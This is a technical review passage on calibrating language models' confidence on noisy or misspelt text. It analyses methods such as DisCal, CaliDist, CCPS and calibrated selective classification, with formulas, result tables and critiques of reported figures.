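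If language models behave like linear classifiers, more pretraining should help with ordinary typos, which rarely destroy all the evidence for an answer. It should help less where an attacker can replace enough words to cancel a cue, because a model with plenty of data would learn to ignore that cue. The analogy may not hold, since a language model can use a text in many ways that a single weight doesn't capture.

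### Size and confidence on clean text

Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining image models reduced their calibration error, measured with a close relative of ECE, from 2.9% to 1.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 10.3% to 2.5% on CIFAR-100. Neither the pretraining nor the fine-tuning used robust training, so the result doesn't show what pretraining does for a robust network. The benefit might not carry over, because ordinary image networks tend to be overconfident and pretraining may have helped by lowering their confidence. The robust networks of Emde and colleagues were underconfident, so lowering their confidence would have made their calibration worse.

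Among language models, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* reports clean calibration for five models of four different sizes, again without robust training:

| Model | Sentence inference: ECE | Misleading sentence pairs: ECE | Emergency patients: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1-0.8B | 3.7% | 21.3% | 63.7% / 15.1% |
| Tev1-4B | 2.9% | 3.0% | 98.0% / 10.8% |
| Nimble-9B | 2.4% | 8.7% | 99.7% / 9.0% |
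| Clef-Flash-9B | 6.9% | 7.5% | 97.3% / 9.8% |
| Clef-27B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 100% / 9.1% |

Going from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters improved calibration on every task, and greatly on the misleading pairs, but there was no steady trend beyond that. The last column also shows that large models can be underconfident on clean text even without robust training. Clef-27B sorted all 150 patients correctly, so its ECE of 9.1% means its average confidence was about 91%. A system with a 95% confidence threshold would needlessly withhold some of these answers. The smallest model was overconfident on the same task, with 78% confidence and 64% accuracy.

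This matters for any test of robust calibration training at several model sizes. If a large model is 9 points underconfident before the training and 11 points afterwards, the training accounts for only 2 of those points. Temperature scaling removed Clef-27B's error on this task entirely, so it can correct this kind of underconfidence when labelled data are available. Larger models may abstain in words less often for other reasons, as the larger Gemma 4 models tested by Ling and colleagues did.

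The effect of model size on the underconfidence caused by robust training has been predicted but not measured. The prediction is based on the finding that larger models lose less accuracy to typos. Howe et al. and Turbal et al. trained models of different sizes for robustness, but measured accuracy and not calibration. The comparison of decision models measured calibration at different sizes, but did not include robust training. To measure the effect, researchers could train several sizes of one model family with and without perturbations, and record mean confidence and accuracy on clean text. They would also have to compare the models at equal accuracy under noise. Otherwise a large model could appear less underconfident simply because its training had made it less robust.

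## Calibrators that leave the model's answers unchanged

A separate calibrator changes only the confidence attached to each answer, so it can't lower accuracy if the system answers every question. It can still make the system underconfident, and this matters once the system declines questions below a threshold $\tau$. With $\hat c$ as the calibrated confidence, the share of all questions that the system answers correctly is

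$$P(\text{right and } \hat c \ge \tau).$$

This share falls whenever the calibrator lowers the confidence in right answers below the threshold. The calibrator can therefore still cause two of the three problems, underconfidence and needless abstention.

### Five answers and a gate

Zhang and colleagues designed DisCal for mathematics problems with typos. The model solves the same problem five times, with some randomness in each attempt. The system gives the user the first answer and uses all five to judge how far to trust it. If $\pi(z)$ is the share of the five answers equal to $z$, DisCal computes their entropy $H$ and their agreement $S$:

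$$H=-\sum_z \pi(z)\log\pi(z), \qquad S=\max_z \pi(z).$$

The third signal, $C$, is the model's own probability for its first answer. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the $T$ tokens $a_1,\dots,a_T$ in the final answer to problem $Q$:

$$C=\exp\Bigl(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(a_t\mid Q,a_{<t})\Bigr).$$

DisCal then multiplies this probability by a gate $g$:

$$\hat c = g\,C, \qquad g=\sigma(w_H H+w_S S+b), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

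Zhang and colleagues fitted the three parameters on school mathematics problems in which 30% of the words had a typo. The training loss adds two penalties to the Brier score, one for ranking wrong answers above right ones and one for gaps between confidence and accuracy. The fitted values were $w_H=-3.11$, $w_S=1.21$ and $b=0.90$. They also tested an untrained version with $w_H=-1$, $w_S=1$ and $b=0$.

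Five answers can split in only seven ways, so the gate has only seven possible values:

| Split of the five answers | Untrained gate | Trained gate |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 4–1 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 3–2 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| 2–2–1 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 2–1–1–1 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| All different | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The gate doesn't depend on whether the first answer is the most common one. If the other four attempts all give the same, different answer, the first answer still gets a gate of 0.58, as it would if it were one of four matching answers.

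DisCal works well on the kind of noise it trained on. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with typos in 30% of the words, as ECE / AUROC:

| Source of confidence | Simple arithmetic | School mathematics | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 26.7% / 64.4% | 35.8% / 57.7% | 47.2% / 68.5% |
| Share of votes for the most common answer | 8.8% / 75.8% | 14.1% / 81.2% | 28.2% / 74.4% |
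| DisCal, untrained | 13.2% / 83.0% | 12.5% / 84.3% | 10.8% / 88.8% |
| DisCal, trained | 5.2% / 82.5% | 4.9% / 84.9% | 8.0% / 89.0% |

Training mainly corrected the scale of the confidence scores and hardly changed how well they rank the answers. The same three parameters gave ECEs of 5% to 11% on three other models.

### What the gate does to clean text

The function $\sigma$ is always below 1, so DisCal can only lower confidence. The gate is largest when all five answers are the same. Its maximum in the untrained version is $\sigma(1)\approx0.73$, which caps confidence at 73%. In the trained version the maximum is $\sigma(2.11)\approx0.89$, so a system that requires 90% confidence would decline every question, clean or noisy. The cap already makes the DeepSeek model underconfident on noisy competition problems, where its answers were right 91% to 94% of the time when its calibrated confidence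 was between 80% and 89%.

Zhang and colleagues don't report DisCal's calibration on clean problems, and their tests of different noise levels start at typos in 10% of the words, but their figures allow a rough estimate. The average entropy on school mathematics was 0.42 with typos in 30% of the words and 0.24 with typos in 10%. If entropy falls linearly with the typo rate, it is about 0.16 on clean problems. The trained gate then averages between 0.77 and 0.81, whatever mix of splits among the model's five answers produces that entropy. The DeepSeek model's own confidence on clean problems was about 95%, so DisCal would lower it to about 74–77%. Accuracy was 85.7%, so the model would go from roughly 10 points overconfident to roughly 10 points underconfident. If the model gave five identical answers to every clean problem, DisCal would lower its average confidence only to 85%, close to its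 accuracy.

This is a milder form of the averaging effect described earlier. DisCal's training data contain no clean problems, and agreement among the answers only partly distinguishes clean problems from noisy ones.

Results on mild noise fit this estimate. Swapping neighbouring letters did much less damage than replacing letters. For school mathematics, DisCal cut ECE from 55.7% to 9.6% on replaced letters, but only from 14.9% to 12.6% on swapped ones. For simple arithmetic with swapped letters, ECE fell only from 11.6% to 11.4%. The gate may have turned moderate overconfidence into moderate underconfidence, though ECE alone isn't enough to confirm this. AUROC in the same test rose from 66% to 90%, so a system with a retuned threshold could still benefit.

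With an 80% threshold, DisCal accepts an answer only if all five attempts agree, because one differing answer caps confidence at 58%. If a model solves a particular clean problem 95% of the time, the chance that the other four attempts are also right after a right first answer is $0.95^4$, or 81%. DisCal would therefore withhold 19% of the model's right answers to this problem.

Zhang and colleagues give one example with a real user's typos. The question is how much more likely, as a percentage, a die is to show a number above 3 than to show two even numbers in a row. In five attempts, the model gave the expected answer, 25%, three times and 100% twice. DisCal lowered confidence in the expected answer from 99.95% to 38.5%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the typos, but the question is ambiguous even without them. The two probabilities are 50% and 25%, so the first is higher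 by 25 percentage points, or by 100% in relative terms. Five attempts at the question without typos would show whether they mattered.

### Confidence from resistance to pressure

Two other calibrators disturb the model on purpose and treat a stable answer as a sign that it is right. Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, add misleading hints to the prompt, such as a claim that Wikipedia gives a different answer. With $k$ hints, the method measures how often the model changes its answer $\hat y$ and how far its average confidence moves:

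$$\mu=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf 1[\tilde y_j\ne\hat y]\,p'_j, \qquad \delta=\Bigl|\,p-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}p'_j\Bigr|.$$

Here $p$ is the original confidence, and $\tilde y_j$ and $p'_j$ are the answer and confidence after hint $j$. CaliDist divides $1-\mu$ by $\delta$ (plus a tiny constant) and rescales the result to a score $\lambda$ from 0 to 10. It then multiplies $p$ by $\sigma(\beta(\lambda-\alpha))$, choosing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each task from 200 labelled examples.

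This multiplier is also below 1, but it is set using ordinary, unperturbed questions, so it can stay close to 1 where the original confidence was about right. The test questions are unperturbed too, and the hints serve only as probes, so Jawad and Caragea's results show calibration on clean text. For Llama-3.1-8B, average ECE over seven tasks fell from 15.2% to between 4.1% and 4.5%, depending on the kind of hint. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 26.3% to between 3.8% and 5.2%. The headline figure in *CaliDist* is a fall from 23% to 7%. The paper doesn't report accuracy, because the answers don't change, and it doesn't test questions with typos.

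CaliDist can't correct underconfidence, because it multiplies the model's confidence by a number below 1. On a sentence-completion task, the confidence that Gemini 2.0 Flash stated in words had an ECE of 22.6%, and it stayed at 22.6% with every kind of hint. Judging by its other scores, the model got about 90% of the questions right. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most about 10 points of the ECE, and most of the error must have been underconfidence.

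Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, disturb the model internally. Their method, CCPS, takes the list of numbers $h$ from which the model produces an answer token $t$, and pushes it in the direction that makes the token less likely:

$$h_s=h+\epsilon_s\,\frac{\nabla_h\bigl[-\log P(t\mid h)\bigr]}{\bigl\lVert\nabla_h\bigl[-\log P(t\mid h)\bigr]\bigr\rVert}, \qquad \epsilon_s=4,8,12,16,20.$$

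It computes 75 features from the original and disturbed versions, including how large a disturbance it takes to change the token. A small classifier turns these features into a probability that the answer is right. Unlike the two gates, this method can raise confidence as well as lower it.

CCPS was trained and tested on ordinary questions, so its results measure calibration on clean text. Across four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, ECE was 5.8% to 6.5% on multiple-choice MMLU questions and 4.2% to 4.6% on the harder MMLU-Pro. These figures don't show whether the remaining error is underconfidence, because ECE ignores the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

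Khanmohammadi and colleagues also report a 5-point gain in "accuracy", which must mean how often the classifier correctly judges whether an answer is right. Their appendix defines accuracy as the share of the model's answers that are right, but CCPS doesn't change those answers, and Llama-3.1-8B has an "accuracy" of 70.4% on MMLU-Pro although it answered only 34.4% of the questions correctly. A classifier that called all of Llama's answers wrong would already score 65.6%.

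### The price at each use

DisCal needs five full solutions to every problem, which takes a lot of computation when the model reasons at length. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, most of the benefit came from going from one sample to five, and more samples added little. CaliDist needs an extra run for every answer option the model did not choose, so a question with four options takes three extra runs and one with ten takes nine. The hints also lengthen the prompt. On a four-option task about scientific sentences, the three extra runs together used about four times as many input tokens as the original question.

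CCPS takes less compute because the model doesn't generate new answers. For each answer token, it computes one gradient and runs the model's output layer five more times. But it needs the model's internal values, which companies that sell access through an API usually don't provide.

Temperature scaling adds almost no computation per question, so CaliDist's extra runs are worthwhile only if they improve on it. In Jawad and Caragea's tests, temperature scaling gave Llama an average ECE of 7.4%, and CaliDist lowered this by about 3 points. Temperature scaling left Qwen's average ECE at 24.1%, but that comparison is doubtful because raising the temperature can lower confidence substantially, and a well-fitted temperature should have removed much more of such large overconfidence.

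None of this extra computation improves the answers. With typos in 30% of the words, the DeepSeek model still gets only 59.1% of the school mathematics problems right. To reach 95% accuracy on the answers it gives, the system would have to withhold at least 38% of them, even if confidence ranked them perfectly. Training the model to read misspelt words could turn some of those abstentions into right answers. DisCal generates five answers but doesn't use them to choose a better one. A majority vote could do that, but it would change the model's answers, so the guarantee of unchanged accuracy would no longer hold. The guarantee also assumes that the first attempt is the answer the system would have given anyway. If the system normally picks the most probable token at each step, switching to random sampling could change its accuracy.

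### Declining when the confidence is unreliable

An earlier method handles noise by learning when not to trust the confidence score. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, keep a classifier fixed and train a second network, the selector, to accept or decline each input. For a yes-or-no question with outcome $Y$, where $f(X)$ is the confidence that the answer is yes, they want the accepted cases ($g(X)=1$) to satisfy

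$$\mathbb E[Y\mid f(X)=c,\ g(X)=1]=c.$$

The selector should decline inputs whose confidence is wrong, so an input with 50% confidence is acceptable if 50% is the right figure. When the selector declines an input, the system can still answer and withhold only its confidence.

In each training step, the method applies 32 randomly chosen perturbations to the training images, finds the four that leave the accepted images worst calibrated, and trains on those. A separate threshold sets coverage. The training loss uses the squared difference between outcome and confidence as a stand-in for calibration error. This squared difference averages 0.25 for a well-calibrated confidence of 50%, but about 0.05 for one of 95%. Declining uncertain inputs therefore still lowers the loss, even when their confidence is well calibrated.

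On corrupted photographs and lung scans, the selector lowered calibration error by 18% to 25% compared with accepting the most confident inputs, averaged over coverage levels. The training data included none of the corruptions used in the photograph tests. On the lung scans, the selector also declined to make predictions for fewer of the patients who later developed cancer than confidence-based selection did. Fisch and colleagues did not test language models, and they report no results for uncorrupted photographs, so the selector's effect on clean inputs is unknown.

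### Giving the calibrator an estimate of the noise

Fisch and colleagues' selector receives several scores for how unlike the training data an input is, which serve as a rough estimate of noise. A calibrator for text could use such an estimate to correct confidence instead of declining. For DisCal, this would mean adding a term for the estimated percentage of misspelt words, $\nu$:

$$g=\sigma(w_H H+w_S S+b-w_\nu\,\nu).$$

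Suppose that when five answers are identical, the first is right 97% of the time on clean problems and 88% of the time on problems with typos in 30% of the words, and that the model's own probability is 99% in both cases. The present gate gives 88% for both. Raising $b$ from 0.9 to 2.7 and setting $w_\nu$ to 0.06 gives 97% on clean problems and 88% on noisy ones. Learning these values would require both clean and noisy problems in the training data. Small errors in the noise estimate would also change confidence only a little. If a spelling checker mistook names and technical terms for typos and flagged 10% of the words in a clean problem, confidence would be 95.5% instead of 97%.

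The estimate could also reduce computation. A system could solve each problem once and make the other four attempts only if the text looks noisy. If it flagged 10% of inputs, it would average 1.4 attempts per problem instead of 5. For the remaining inputs, it would use the model's own confidence, which may need a separate correction, since the DeepSeek model was already overconfident on clean problems.

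A noise estimate alone doesn't fix the confidence ranking when typos harm some inputs more than others. In the earlier example, the model did better on short commands than on long ones when the text was clean, but much worse on the short ones when the text had typos. Lowering confidence by the same amount on all noisy commands would still rank the short ones above the long ones. The calibrator would also need the command's length, or another sign of how much the typo matters.

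Calibration is harder for text from non-native writers because a count of misspellings leaves out wrong prepositions and includes consistent misspellings that the model may handle without difficulty. The calibrator would have to learn from real text by non-native writers, with labels showing which of the model's answers were right.
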